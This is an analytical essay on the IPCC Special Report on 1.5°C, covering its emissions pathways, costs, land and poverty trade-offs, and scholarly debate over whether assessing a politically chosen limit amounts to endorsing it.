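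The IPCC Special Report on 1.5°C drew on 90 pathways for 1.5°C and 132 for 2°C. Only nine of the 90 were likely to stay below 1.5°C throughout the century. Another 44 had a limited overshoot, generally less than 0.1°C, and 37 went higher before returning below 1.5°C. Researchers had produced these pathways for many different studies, so the set is not a random sample of possible futures, and a feature shared by half of the pathways does not necessarily have a 50% chance of occurring.

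### The figures for 1.5°C and 2°C

Allen, Babiker and colleagues, who drafted the *Summary for Policymakers*, compared the 1.5°C pathways that have little or no overshoot with pathways that stay below 2°C:

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% (40–60%) | About 25% (10–30%) |
| Net zero carbon dioxide | Around 2050 (2045–2055) | Around 2070 (2065–2080) |
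| Cut in industry's carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, from 2010 | 65–90% | 50–80% |
| Low-emission share of energy for transport in 2050 | 35–65% | 25–45% |

The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the pathways. The comparison probably understates how much harder it is to stay within 1.5°C, because the 2°C pathways had to have at least a two-in-three chance of staying below their limit, while the 1.5°C pathways needed only an even chance.

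The year 2030 is a point on the modelled curves, not a physical threshold, though campaigners and journalists soon turned the 45% cut into a deadline of "twelve years". Missing that cut would mean having to cut emissions faster afterwards. If emissions had stayed at 42 billion tonnes a year for ten years from 2018, 160 billion of the 580 billion tonnes would have remained. To stay within that amount, emissions falling in a straight line would then have had to reach zero in less than eight years.

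The report also gave the level of greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 that would be consistent with 1.5°C, which governments had left unspecified in Paris. In half of the pathways with little or no overshoot, it was 25–30 billion tonnes, compared with the 40 billion that the Paris decision had given for 2°C. The summary estimated that national pledges would lead to emissions of 52–58 billion tonnes in 2030, roughly double the 1.5°C range and broadly in line with about 3°C of warming by 2100.

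Keeping to 1.5°C would require investment in the energy system of about $2.4 trillion a year from 2016 to 2035 (in 2010 dollars), or around 2.5% of the world economy. Total energy investment from 2016 to 2050 would be about 12% higher than for 2°C, with a range of 3–24%. The mix of investment would change more, with yearly investment in low-carbon energy and efficiency rising to about six times its 2015 level by 2050.

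Energy investment would be about $830 billion a year higher in pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C than in pathways without new climate policies. This estimate comes from only six models, with figures ranging from $150 billion to $1.7 trillion, and four of the six 1.5°C pathways had a higher overshoot.

The marginal cost rises threefold to fourfold, a figure the summary includes at Saudi Arabia's request, but the total cost could rise much less. If a factory has to cut its emissions by nine tonnes at $50 a tonne, and a stricter rule then requires a tenth tonne that costs $200, the marginal cost quadruples but the total bill rises by less than half, from $450 to $650. It is unknown whether the same is true of the world economy, because the IPCC found too little research on the total cost of the 1.5°C pathways to assess it.

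### Four ways to meet the same limit

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2018) presents four illustrative pathways, P1 to P4, to show different ways the world could meet the limit. In P1, people use much less energy while living standards rise, especially in poorer countries, and new forests are the only form of carbon removal. In P2, countries cooperate and manage land well, and people eat healthier diets. In P3, society and technology develop much as they have in the past, and most of the emissions cuts come from changing how the world produces energy and goods. In P4, people around the world come to travel a lot and eat a lot of meat, and they rely on technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air afterwards.

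| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy demand in 2050, from 2010 | −32% | +2% | +21% | +44% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, from 2010 | −58% | −47% | −41% | +4% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, from 2010 | −93% | −95% | −91% | −97% |
| Overshoot | None or limited | None or limited | None or limited | Higher |
| Carbon dioxide removed through bioenergy by 2100, billion tonnes | 0 | 151 | 414 | 1,191 |
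| Land for energy crops in 2050, million km² | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

All four pathways nearly eliminate net emissions by 2050, with P4 making the deepest cut, but they differ in ways that a government couldn't see from the net-zero date alone. In P4, emissions are still higher in 2030 than they were in 2010, so the world exceeds its carbon budget and has to remove the excess from the air. By 2100 it removes about 28 years' worth of emissions at the 2017 rate, using energy crops grown on an area nearly as large as Australia.

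Carbon removal has two uses in these pathways. Before net zero, it helps the world stay within the budget by offsetting emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from aircraft. After net zero, it can bring the temperature back down after an overshoot. All the 1.5°C pathways need some removal because, even in those with little or no overshoot, the world emits about 650–1,270 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century before any removal is subtracted, which is more than the 580 billion tonnes available for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C.

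Using carbon dioxide removal to reverse an overshoot is riskier. Nobody had yet deployed a removal technology on a large scale, and scientists did not know how well the climate would respond to falling carbon dioxide levels. Allen and colleagues wrote that reversing an overshoot of 0.2°C or more might require removing carbon dioxide faster than the world can.

P4 is hard to believe by the report's own figures. Its bioenergy would remove an average of about 15 billion tonnes of CO2 a year over the eighty years from 2020, but the report estimated that bioenergy could remove at most 5 billion tonnes a year by mid-century. The report included P4 to show a range of approaches, and its summary explains that the four pathways are not central estimates or requirements. Because the summary presents them side by side, readers could still take them as equally realistic.

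P1 avoids this problem but requires energy demand to fall by nearly a third while the world gets richer. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in De Pryck and Hulme, object that all four pathways rely on new technology and leave the economic order unchanged.

### Is 1.5°C feasible?

The report does not answer this question with a yes or a no. The authors divided feasibility into six kinds, which correspond roughly to these questions:

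- Geophysical: does the climate still allow it?
- Environmental and ecological: is there enough land and water, and can ecosystems bear it?
- Technological: do the technologies exist, and can they grow fast enough?
- Economic: can the world pay for it?
- Socio-cultural: would people accept it and change how they live?
- Institutional: are governments and other organisations able to carry it out?

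The report said with medium confidence that past emissions alone were unlikely to cause 1.5°C of warming, which means that staying within the limit was still physically possible. It found that technology had changed at the necessary speed before, but only in particular sectors and places, and never on the necessary scale. It also said with high confidence that solar power, wind power and electricity storage had become substantially more feasible within a few years.

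Combining the answers into one verdict requires a decision about how to weigh them. If the climate and the technology allow 1.5°C but voters will not accept the policies, two people who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether it is feasible. The last two questions also depend partly on what governments do. If the IPCC declared 1.5°C infeasible because governments would not act, it would be predicting the behaviour of the same governments that have to approve its report, and it might give them a reason not to try.

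The Special Report on 1.5°C described the conditions under which warming could be kept within the limit. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which modelling teams tried to do this in five hypothetical worlds, based on the shared socio-economic pathways. All six models met the limit in a world that emphasises sustainability. Four of six did so in a middle-of-the-road world, two of four in a world with rapid growth based on fossil fuels, and one of three in a very unequal world. In a world of rival regions with a large population and little cooperation, no model kept warming to 1.5°C, or even to 2°C.

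These results are useful, but they do not measure the probability of success. A model can fail because it omits an option, such as meat grown from cells or synthetic animal feed. It can also succeed too easily if it assumes, for instance, that markets work smoothly and that every country starts cooperating in 2020. The published pathways include only the runs that found a solution. P4 comes from the fossil-fuelled world, and the summary does not show that half of the models found no solution there.

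In a finding that delegates had fought over in Incheon, the report came close to ruling out staying within 1.5°C if countries did no more than they had pledged until 2030. The world would then have to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in less than fifteen years, and even that would work only if the climate turned out to be less sensitive than expected. Governments could still change their pledges, though.

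### Land, food and poverty

In the pathways with little or no overshoot, energy crops take up to 6 million square kilometres of additional land by 2050, equivalent to about 40% of the world's cropland in 2005. The change in forest area ranges from a loss of 2 million square kilometres to a gain of 9.5 million. Much of the land comes from pasture, which shrinks by between 0.5 and 11 million square kilometres. Pathways for 2°C involve changes of similar size, so these land-use changes are mostly a problem of relying on crops and forests to deal with carbon dioxide, whichever limit governments choose.

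The models assume that farms become more productive or that people eat less meat, which frees this land without reducing the food supply. In one scenario, average cereal yields rise from about 3 tonnes per hectare in 2010 to more than 5 tonnes in 2100. This is conceivable, since yields tripled between 1965 and 2010. But if yields stagnate and governments subsidise energy crops anyway, food prices may rise, which would hurt the poorest people most because they spend the largest share of their income on food.

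The Special Report on 1.5°C used the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to look for side effects of cutting emissions. Cuts would generally help with health, clean energy and the oceans, and cleaner air would prevent millions of early deaths. But the IPCC also found a risk that they would harm the goals on poverty, hunger, water and access to energy. The possible benefits outnumbered the possible harms.

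That count is only partly reassuring, because it does not measure how much each effect matters to the people concerned. Modest progress on several other goals does not compensate a family that can no longer afford enough rice. The report said the net effect would depend on how fast emissions were cut, which measures were used and how governments managed the change. Pathways with low energy demand, such as P1, had the most benefits and the fewest harms. Countries and regions that depend on fossil fuels would face risks to their income and jobs, and the summary suggested diversifying their economies in response.

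Allen and colleagues had high confidence that redistributive policies could protect the poor and would cost a small fraction of what cutting emissions would. They did not estimate how likely governments were to adopt these policies.

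## The view that a panel can assess a limit without endorsing it

The IPCC holds that its authors told governments what a 1.5°C limit would involve and left them to decide whether to pursue it. When its leaders presented the report in October 2018, reporters repeatedly asked whether they were optimistic that governments would act. According to the Guardian's *IPCC climate change report calls for urgent action* (2018), they said yes, but added, "We've done our job, we've passed the message on. It's their responsibility". Jim Skea said it was "up to the governments to decide that last step of feasibility". A week earlier, in a news agency story carried by Rappler, Henri Waisman, one of the report's authors, had said the goal was to give policymakers as much information as possible "so they can step up to their responsibilities".

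These statements could be no more than a polite way of avoiding blame. But there is a serious argument behind them, which goes like this:

1. Governments supply the limit, as they did in Paris.
2. Scientists supply conditional findings about it.
3. Those findings are true or false whether or not anyone wants the limit.
4. The choice therefore stays with governments, which have to answer for it.

Much of the argument's force comes from the claim that the findings hold whatever people want. One finding is that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. A campaigner on an atoll may conclude that countries should start closing coal plants at once, while a minister whose country has just built twenty of them may conclude that 1.5°C is out of reach and that the money would be better spent on sea walls. They disagree about the limit, but both rely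 on the 45% figure. If the finding endorsed 1.5°C, the minister could not use it to argue against that limit.

The reason for leaving the choice of limit to governments is accountability. Voters, at least in a democracy, can remove a government that picks a ruinous limit, but they can't remove the experts who assess it.

### Why scientists had not supplied a limit

The argument would be weaker if scientists had already worked out a safe level of warming, because the IPCC could then have assessed that level instead of a negotiated number. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2015) wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had clearly justified or defended 2°C as safe, although many people thought one had. They did not think science alone could do so. Governments had settled on 2°C because they considered it both achievable and tolerable.

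Knutti and colleagues compared choosing a climate target to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads. Engineers can tell a town how much further a car travels before stopping at 50 kilometres an hour than at 30, and how many minutes drivers would lose by slowing down, but they can't tell it how many minutes of drivers' time a child's broken leg is worth. A single limit will also be too low for motorways and too high near schools. A global temperature limit has the same drawback, as African governments had complained in Copenhagen.

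The IPCC compared 1.5°C with 2°C throughout the report, and both limits began as political proposals. If 2°C had been a scientific result, studying 1.5°C on request might have looked like giving in to a lobby. Knutti and colleagues thought scientists should compare the consequences of different proposals. They asked researchers to work out how the local effects of 2°C would differ from those of 1.5°C or 2.5°C, and left it to society to agree on which risks were acceptable.

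One of these critics, Joeri Rogelj, later helped write the 1.5°C report. In 2015 he and his colleagues had described the debate about a lower target as "strongly at odds" with what countries were doing. They called it moot because governments had to take much the same immediate decisions for 1.5°C as for 2°C. Rogelj told IIASA (2015), the research institute in Austria where he worked, that policymakers had to consider what could count as safe. Less than three years later, he was a leading author of the chapter on pathways and helped draft the summary. His case shows that an author could describe what 1.5°C would take without having campaigned for it, though it doesn't prove that the report was neutral.

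### Mapmakers and navigators

The most developed version of the IPCC's position comes from Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired its working group on cutting emissions during the fifth assessment, and his colleague Martin Kowarsch. Their 2015 paper, *Cartography of pathways*, compares the scientists who write an assessment to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The mapmakers show where each route leads, what it costs and what else happens along the way, so that the navigators can choose where to go.

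Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the simple division of labour that this resembles, in which politicians choose a goal and experts find the best means to it without making value judgements. They call that picture "decisionist" and object that the means have side effects that may change what people think of the goal. They give the hypothetical example of a government that wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and farmers respond by growing more energy crops. Food prices rise, and clearing land for the crops releases carbon dioxide. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and it may even reconsider the 2°C limit.

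On this account, a useful assessment can lead a government to change its goal. This makes the mapmaker model a better defence of the 1.5°C report than the simple division of labour. Authors who treated 1.5°C as beyond question would have looked only for the cheapest way of meeting it. The report also covers what the emissions cuts might do to food, land and jobs, which a government needs to know to reconsider its goal.

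The model is also more demanding. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think no scientific finding is entirely free of values, so authors can't stay neutral just by sticking to the facts. In their view, authors have to be open about disputed assumptions and map several alternatives that reflect opposing political views. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

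The 1.5°C report only partly meets this standard. Its four illustrative pathways do reflect different ideas about how people should live. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch had suggested that the IPCC compare worlds at 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C, and the report covers only the first two in any detail. National pledges were broadly in line with about 3°C, so policymakers received only a rough account of the world they were heading for. Governments were largely responsible, since they had restricted the comparison when they approved the report's outline in Bangkok.

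Some philosophers think scientists can keep value judgements out of their findings. The usual objection is that anyone who announces a finding has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists can avoid the decision by stating their uncertainty carefully, and uses the IPCC as his example. An author who writes "medium confidence" leaves readers to decide whether medium is good enough for their purposes. A response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and remains open to the objection.

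Betz's critic is probably right, because somebody has to decide which of many uncertain findings belong in a short summary. But the defence of the 1.5°C report doesn't depend on which of them is right. Deciding that the evidence on coral is strong enough to publish is a kind of value judgement, but a different one from deciding that the world should limit warming to 1.5°C.

### Sorting the summary's sentences

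The approved summary is the best place to check whether the IPCC did what it claimed. Besides conditional findings, it contains descriptive sentences, which report how things are, and evaluative ones, which judge that something is good or bad, or that somebody ought to do it. Here are six sentences from the text that Allen and colleagues drafted:

| Subject | Key phrase | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
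| Warming that humans have caused so far | "approximately 1.0°C" | Descriptive |
| Coral reefs at 1.5°C | "projected to decline by a further 70–90%" | Conditional |
| Pathways with little or no overshoot | "would require rapid and far-reaching transitions" | Conditional |
| Current national pledges | "would not limit global warming to 1.5°C" | Conditional |
| Unique and threatened systems between 1.5°C and 2°C | "from high to very high risk" | Conditional, with an evaluative rating |
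| Development that aims to limit warming to 1.5°C | "Social justice and equity are core aspects" | Evaluative |

Most of the summary's findings are conditional. The word "should" appears only once in the numbered paragraphs, and there it means "if": the tropics and the southern subtropics would suffer the largest effects on economic growth "should global warming increase from 1.5°C to 2°C". The summary contains no instructions to governments, whereas the facilitators of the expert dialogue had advised them in Message 10 to push the limit as low as possible.

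The sentence on social justice is the clearest exception. The IPCC gave it "high confidence", but it is hard to think of evidence that would lower that rating. The sentence could be a definition, under which no development path counts as "climate-resilient" unless it is fair, or a prediction that fair policies work better, which researchers could test. As written, it reads mostly as a statement of what the authors and governments value.

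Even so, it does not endorse 1.5°C. It concerns how countries should limit warming, and a government could agree with all of it while preferring a limit of 2°C.

### "Avoid", "need" and "risk"

Some of the summary's conditional sentences contain words that sound like advice. A reader can test such a sentence by rewriting it without the word and checking whether it still states the same finding.

The word "avoid" can be used without endorsing the limit. Allen and colleagues wrote that "avoiding overshoot" and reliance on large-scale carbon removal "can only be achieved" if emissions start to decline well before 2030. The wording suggests that overshoot is bad, since people usually avoid things they dislike. But they could have made the same claim by writing that if emissions do not start to fall well before 2030, the world will either overshoot 1.5°C or have to rely on removing a great deal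 of carbon later. A reader who doesn't mind overshoot can accept that claim.

Saying that something is needed for a stated purpose doesn't endorse that purpose. A passenger needs a ticket to board a train, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to travel. The summary's statement that "effective governance is needed" is of this kind, because the sentence also gives the purposes, which are to limit the damage that carbon removal could do to farming and wildlife and to make sure the carbon stays stored.

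People often leave out the purpose when they repeat the finding. Allen and colleagues reported that coal's share of electricity falls to nearly zero by 2050 in pathways that meet the limit with little or no overshoot. The Guardian's headline said the report called "for urgent action to phase out fossil fuels", but the summary contains no such call. The journalists left out the condition of meeting the limit, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to repeat when governments had already promised to pursue that limit.

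The word "risk" is harder to remove. Edenhofer and Kowarsch list it, along with "vulnerability" and "development", among the words that both describe and judge. An author could replace it with a list of events and their probabilities, but would still have to choose which events to list, and would leave out the harmless ones. Calling the loss of a reef a risk therefore assumes that the loss would be bad.

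Almost everyone shares that assumption, including people who oppose the 1.5°C limit. The ratings are more open to dispute because they rest on expert judgement. But getting from a risk to a limit takes a further judgement, since someone could accept that the risk to reefs is "very high" at 2°C and still think that saving them would cost poor countries too much.

### Is a list of harms advice?

Critics can argue that the IPCC implicitly endorsed the limit. Nearly every comparison in the summary's section on impacts favours 1.5°C over 2°C. On this view, a long list of harms that would be worse at 2°C amounts to advice, even without the word "should".

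Some sympathetic readers did take the report as advice. The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, called it a good example of dialogue between science and politics, in which scientists had presented the options and policymakers now had to decide. The institute then said the report put governments under enormous pressure because "what has to be done is now written in black and white".

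The IPCC cannot fairly be blamed for the direction of the evidence. If more warming does more damage, an honest list of the damage will favour less warming, and the IPCC could have balanced it only by leaving things out. In *Rigorous and Relevant*, a study of the IPCC's special reports, Provost (2019) argues that politics may inform the questions the IPCC asks but not its answers. He adds that the panel should be open about relevant facts even when they appear to favour a particular policy.

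Like the facilitators' "defence line", a list of harms cannot single out 1.5°C, because it is always an argument for less warming. Anyone defending a particular limit also has to consider the cost of meeting it.

The summary lists costs and risks of the stricter limit, including much higher marginal costs, competition between energy crops and food, possible setbacks on poverty and hunger, and lost income in regions that depend on fossil fuels. An author who wanted only to promote 1.5°C would have had good reason to leave these out, so their inclusion is a good answer to the charge that the IPCC concealed the case against the limit.

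The summary's list of the costs of cutting emissions is a weaker answer to the charge that it leans towards 1.5°C, because most of those costs come with a remedy. The cuts might make hunger worse "if not managed carefully", redistribution "can resolve" many of the conflicts with development goals, and diversification can help regions that depend on coal or oil. The summary also offers remedies for the harms of warming, such as sea defences and better irrigation, but there it adds that adaptation has limits even at 1.5°C. It does not state the limits of redistribution as plainly.

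A larger problem is that the report omits the total cost because there was too little research. The authors reported that climate damage would slow economic growth less at 1.5°C than at 2°C, but that comparison leaves out the cost of cutting emissions. A finance minister could learn from the summary how the extra half-degree would affect reefs, harvests and coasts, but not whether preventing it would be worth the money.

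This gap helps the IPCC because recommending 1.5°C would have required weighing the avoided harm against the total cost, which the IPCC openly said it could not do. But a reader who sees detailed harms beside an unknown cost may well treat the cost as small. The summary is more useful to people who argue for 1.5°C than to people who argue against it, although it does not include an argument for the limit.

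### What the IPCC said outside the approved text

The IPCC was less careful when it announced the report. In Incheon, Caribbean states had got a reference to the "benefits" of 1.5°C removed. Two days after governments approved the summary, the IPCC (2018) promised "clear benefits to people and natural ecosystems" in the second sentence of its press release. In the same release, the co-chair Valérie Masson-Delmotte called it "good news" that some of the necessary actions were already under way, which is good news only to someone who wants the limit met.

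At the press conference, one of the speakers said it was "very clear that half a degree matters", according to a copy of the Guardian's coverage kept by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. This could mean that scientists can detect the difference, which is a finding, or that the difference is worth the trouble of preventing, which is a value judgment. Piers Forster, a lead author of the chapter on pathways, clearly endorsed the limit when he told the Guardian that keeping warming to 1.5°C was "barely feasible" but "a battle worth winning".

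Forster was free to say so as a citizen, and his opinion does not alter the carbon budget. But many IPCC authors hold themselves to a stricter rule. Gundersen interviewed some of them for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they try to keep moral and political values out of what they tell policymakers and what they say in public about political issues. Skea kept closer to this rule than Forster did. In 2023, by then the IPCC's chair, he called the 1.5°C target "a big ask", according to Axios' *UN climate panel chair* (2023).

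The press release is harder to excuse than an interview, because the IPCC issued it in its own name. Governments had spent a week arguing over the wording of the summary, but far more people probably heard about the report from the press release and the news stories based on it than from the summary.

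## The view that the commission made the panel endorse the limit

Most critics of the IPCC's position accept that the approved summary makes no recommendations. They object to the IPCC's earlier decision to assess a limit that politicians had picked. Cointe and Guillemot write that the IPCC "endorsed this policy-driven target when it produced" the report. If they are right, the endorsement does not depend on how the summary is worded.

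This complaint rests on the idea of normalisation, in which an expert assessment makes a contested aim or option seem accepted. Suppose a town council can't agree on whether to build a bridge at the old mill, and asks its engineers to study the site. The engineers recommend nothing. But a year later the council has drawings, costs and traffic forecasts for the mill and nothing comparable for anywhere else, so its members start arguing about how wide the bridge should be without ever having decided that the mill was the right place.

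Something similar had already happened with carbon capture and storage, the technique of catching carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and burying it. The IPCC paid it little attention in the 1990s. In 2001 the parties to the climate convention asked for a short paper on it, and the IPCC instead wrote a full special report, published in 2005. IPCC leaders repeatedly pressed the scientists writing the chapter on underground storage for clear figures on safety and capacity. The figures circulated widely in the press, and experts and officials came to treat the technique, perhaps rightly, as a standard way of cutting emissions, although the IPCC had never recommended it.

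Critics of the 1.5°C report describe several ways in which commissioning it won acceptance for the limit, and a good reply to one argument may not answer the others.

### The request redirected research

*Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) draws on interviews with some of the report's authors and traces the report's origins through documents. It examines how the IPCC organises research, whereas most studies of the IPCC examine its influence on policy. It also examines how 1.5°C turned from "an unrealistic political target" into "a symbol of climate action".

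Many scientists had wanted nothing to do with the 1.5°C limit. CICERO's *Introducing 1.5* summarises a study by the French historian of science Hélène Guillemot, who found that the mention of 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement surprised and even shocked many climate researchers. In a 2009 Guardian survey, 85% of climate scientists did not believe the world could stay within even the easier limit of 2°C. Guillemot concluded that researchers now had to report on a target they knew to be unattainable to satisfy a political agenda.

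They did the work anyway, because the IPCC needed it. Livingston and Rummukainen argue that 1.5°C became a "boundary object", something that different groups can share without agreeing on what it means. A climate modeller treats 1.5°C as a temperature at which to run a simulation, while a negotiator from Tuvalu treats it as a condition of the country's survival. Once the modeller has produced maps and error ranges for 1.5°C, the negotiator's demand looks more scientific, although the maps don't show that 1.5°C is the right limit.

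Researchers often study questions that other people ask and fund, and asking a question does not determine the answer. The new experiments could have found hardly any difference between 1.5°C and 2°C, and the IPCC did not find a clear difference in drought for most regions. Politics had also shaped the earlier research. Scientists knew much more about 2°C than about 1.5°C largely because European ministers had chosen 2°C in 1996 and other governments had followed. The request from Paris partly corrected that imbalance.

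CICERO also points out that the move from "science first" to "politics first" gave more power to the most vulnerable countries, which have few climate scientists and little influence over what scientists elsewhere study. Without the request, these countries would probably have waited a long time for an answer about 1.5°C.

Nearly all the new work compared the same two temperatures, and a government might reasonably have concluded that scientists didn't consider 1.7°C or 3°C worth studying. Livingston and Rummukainen's argument is strong on this point, and it holds even if nobody biased a result.

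### Two sources of authority that lean on each other

Cointe and Guillemot make the broader claim that climate science and climate politics have a "codependency", in which each adjusts to the other. They use this to explain how governments came to organise climate action around what Cointe, speaking to Daily Sabah, called "an almost impossible target".

Politicians and scientists depend on each other to justify the limit. For example, a minister who has to close a coal mine is unlikely to persuade the miners by saying that delegates in Paris agreed on 1.5°C, so the minister says that the science requires it. Scientists cannot choose a limit without breaking the IPCC's neutrality rule, so if anyone asks why they are studying 1.5°C, they say that governments chose it. Both statements are partly true, and together they allow both groups to avoid defending the number.

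Something similar had happened with 2°C. Bård Lahn, in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme, describes how the European Union adopted 2°C because it trusted the underlying science. The public also tended to see it as a scientific limit, often associating it with the IPCC, while scientists usually called it political. In Lahn's account, the IPCC helped sustain both views. It never endorsed a temperature limit, but it increasingly arranged its findings by temperature, which made it seem natural to express a limit that way.

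An Atlantic article of February 2023, *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, drew on Cointe and Guillemot's history to point out that 1.5°C began as a moral statement and is not a known threshold in the climate. It also named companies that claimed to be aligning their operations with 1.5°C, including Saudi Aramco, the oil company of the state that had fought hardest against the limit.

Cointe and Guillemot's sentence is wrong if "endorsed" means that the IPCC recommended the 1.5°C limit, as Lahn's account confirms. They are probably right if it means that the IPCC lent the limit credibility, but seriously examining any proposal lends it some credibility, even when the examination finds problems. The IPCC did find difficulties, reporting that the pledges were far too weak and that rapid cuts might raise food prices.

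Codependency is a stronger objection to another part of the IPCC's defence, the claim that governments make the choice and are accountable for it. France's foreign minister told IPCC authors in 2025 that the Paris goal was built on their work. If ministers say that to voters, voters can't hold them responsible for choosing it. The IPCC can't stop ministers from saying this, but its claim to have left the responsibility with governments is weaker if governments pass that responsibility back to the IPCC.

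### Pathways that made the limit look attainable

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) was written before the 1.5°C report came out, and its main example concerns 2°C. The IPCC's older scenarios described plausible futures for society, such as rapid industrialisation, and contained no climate policy. In 2006 the IPCC decided to leave scenario-writing to outside modellers so that it would not be assessing its own work. The modellers also reversed the order of work, starting from the amount of extra heat the planet would trap in 2100 and then looking for a route that led there.

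In September 2007, experts met to choose the end points. They had two candidates for the lowest one, 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a scenario that reached 2.6, and even its members doubted whether it was feasible. The climate researchers Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare, along with others at the meeting, argued that leaving out 2.6 would itself be policy-prescriptive, since politicians could hardly consider a future that scientists had declined to assess.

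The 2.6 pathway then passed a committee's check of its assumptions, logic and calculations, and four modelling teams reproduced it. All four relied on growing energy crops, burning them and burying the carbon dioxide on a scale nobody had tried. Beck and Mahony argue that technical soundness had replaced social plausibility as the test of a scenario. The committee would have found it much harder to check whether people would give up the land for the crops than to check the calculations.

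The pathway went into the IPCC's fifth assessment as evidence that 2°C was still possible, and negotiators took that evidence to Paris. Overshoot and large-scale carbon removal, which had seemed outlandish, became ordinary policy topics. Beck and Mahony call this the "world-making" power of pathways. This power also affects who does the work, because overshoot leaves much of it to later generations and allows countries with high emissions to do less now.

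van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the political*, found a similar sequence behind the 1.5°C report, which they describe as "mutually legitimising interactions" between modellers and policymakers. Resilience's *Our imaginations can help create new climate possibilities* (2022) gives an account of the study, for which the researchers did about two dozen interviews. When the request came, modellers first reached the limit by adding more carbon removal. Campaigners and other experts objected that this ignored alternatives and might threaten food supplies and ecosystems. The modellers then widened their range to include much lower energy demand and different diets, and the resulting scenario became P1 in the summary.

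So the choice of scenarios in the summary depended partly on who had complained about the earlier ones. Van Beek and colleagues think this puts modellers in an awkward position, because policymakers need results that the modellers may not find realistic. Policymakers also want a clear storyline, but a clearer storyline looks more like a recommendation.

A comment on the Oxford Martin School's website is much harsher. Its author points out that Germany has the skill and money to build nuclear power stations but not the political will, so its ability to build them is irrelevant. In the author's view, people who model what they want to happen "lose the thread of reality".

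That criticism is mistaken because the pathways describe what meeting the limit would require, not what will happen. The models could also fail to find a pathway, as they did in a scenario of rivalry between regions. But Beck and Mahony's point still holds, because the pathways with heavy carbon removal depend on infrastructure that nobody has built.

*Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (Hansson, Anshelm and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how the report's authors handled this. It examines all 717 review comments about bioenergy with carbon capture on the second drafts of the summary and two chapters, along with the replies. Many reviewers thought the drafts presented the technique as viable on a large scale. The report's authors accepted much of this criticism and made the uncertainties clearer. When a comment challenged the models' whole approach,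 they tended to reply that they lacked the space or capacity to address it, that it was beyond their mandate, or that it fell outside the science they could use.

Each of those answers may have been fair, given that the authors had eighteen months and rules about what they could cite, but together they left the models' framing unchanged. Hansson and colleagues also cite a count in which only about 0.1% of the scenarios with the strictest targets include any form of carbon removal besides bioenergy and new forests. The IPCC could not have assessed a broad range of alternatives, because researchers had modelled hardly any.

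On carbon removal, the critics' case fits the fifth assessment better than the 1.5°C report. Valérie Masson-Delmotte conceded that the earlier assessment had included carbon removal "not in a fully transparent way". In 2018 the authors warned in the summary that the world might be unable to reverse a large overshoot, and the first pathway they presented did not use bioenergy to remove carbon. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* describes a later proposal from Joeri Rogelj and colleagues that goes further. They would design scenarios around the coming decades rather than the year 2100, so that scenarios can't rely on letting temperatures rise and repairing the damage later.

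Lidskog and Sundqvist, however, write in their chapter in De Pryck and Hulme that when the IPCC includes large investments in nuclear power and carbon removal in many of its pathways, people "can and will" interpret this as support for those technologies. They are surely right about how people will read it. Even authors who describe only what the models contain have to decide how prominently to display it.

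### How 2030 became "twelve years"

Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge, had doubts in 2016 about organising research around one number. Livingston found in her thesis that the IPCC has tended to favour abstract, scientific descriptions of climate change, though she saw signs that the people writing the 1.5°C report were talking more openly about values and differences between disciplines.

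Three years later, Hulme and four co-authors examined what had happened to the number since. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, describe a series of translations, which went roughly like this:

1. In 1992 governments undertook to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate.
2. Negotiators expressed the danger as a temperature, first 2°C and then 1.5°C.
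3. Scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget.
4. Researchers worked out how long the world had before it used up the budget or passed the temperature.
5. Journalists and campaigners announced the result as a deadline.

On the day the 1.5°C report was published, the Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The figure of twelve years comes from the report's finding that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Those dates are 12 and 34 years after 2018.

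The headline kept the first year of the range and dropped the other 22, along with the words "likely" and "if". Most importantly, it presented passing 1.5°C as a catastrophe, whereas in the finding 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C and 1.7°C is worse again. A reader of the headline could easily suppose that nothing done in the thirteenth year would matter.

The report's other figure for 2030, the 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions, made the mistake more convincing because both findings seemed to give a scientific reason for the same deadline.

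Boykoff and Pearman (2019), in *Now or Never*, studied how media coverage of the report shaped deadlines for climate action. Newspapers played a large part, but scientific institutions also contributed. Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany both ran online clocks that counted down the time until the carbon budget for 1.5°C ran out.

The idea of a deadline spread quickly. Asayama and colleagues connect it to the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, proposals for a Green New Deal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. In September 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg submitted the 1.5°C report to the US Congress as her testimony and asked its members to listen to the scientists rather than to her. Many young campaigners took the deadline to be a scientific finding of the report.

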